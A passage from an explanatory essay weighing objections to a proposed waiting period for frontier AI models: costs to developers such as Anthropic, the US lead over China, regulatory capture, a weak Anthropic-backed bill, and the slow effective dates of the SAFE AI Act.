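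Delay also hurts the companies. WLRN quotes President Trump's claim that strong regulation would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Anthropic has pushed back the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and it warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is skeptical because Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the day the delay made headlines. But an index was also adding the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought. Tech Trenches' stronger objection is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so outsiders cannot check that the delay happened.

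Competition with China is a harder problem. Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60- to 90-day wait applied to two models a year, the Americans could lose four to six months of progress annually, and their lead could disappear in one to three years. This is the worst case, since work that doesn't use the new model could continue during the wait. Amodei would also restrict China's access to advanced chips and seek an agreement with its government. But Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

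Another objection is that the plan is a grab for power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argues that rules for the leading laboratories let firms with large legal teams write the law and shut out everyone else. He adds that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length without mentioning how to align the officials who would control it. A waiting period for only the most advanced models would place little direct burden on small companies, but it could hurt new firms just as they caught up with the leaders.

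Large firms could also use their influence to weaken the rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill Anthropic circulated is weaker than a rival proposal in Congress and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. Lawmakers can guard against this by taking advice from people with no stake in the companies, although much of the expertise is within those companies.

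Laws may also take effect too late. The SAFE AI Act would give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues report that most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A developer releasing two models a year would release three more in that time.
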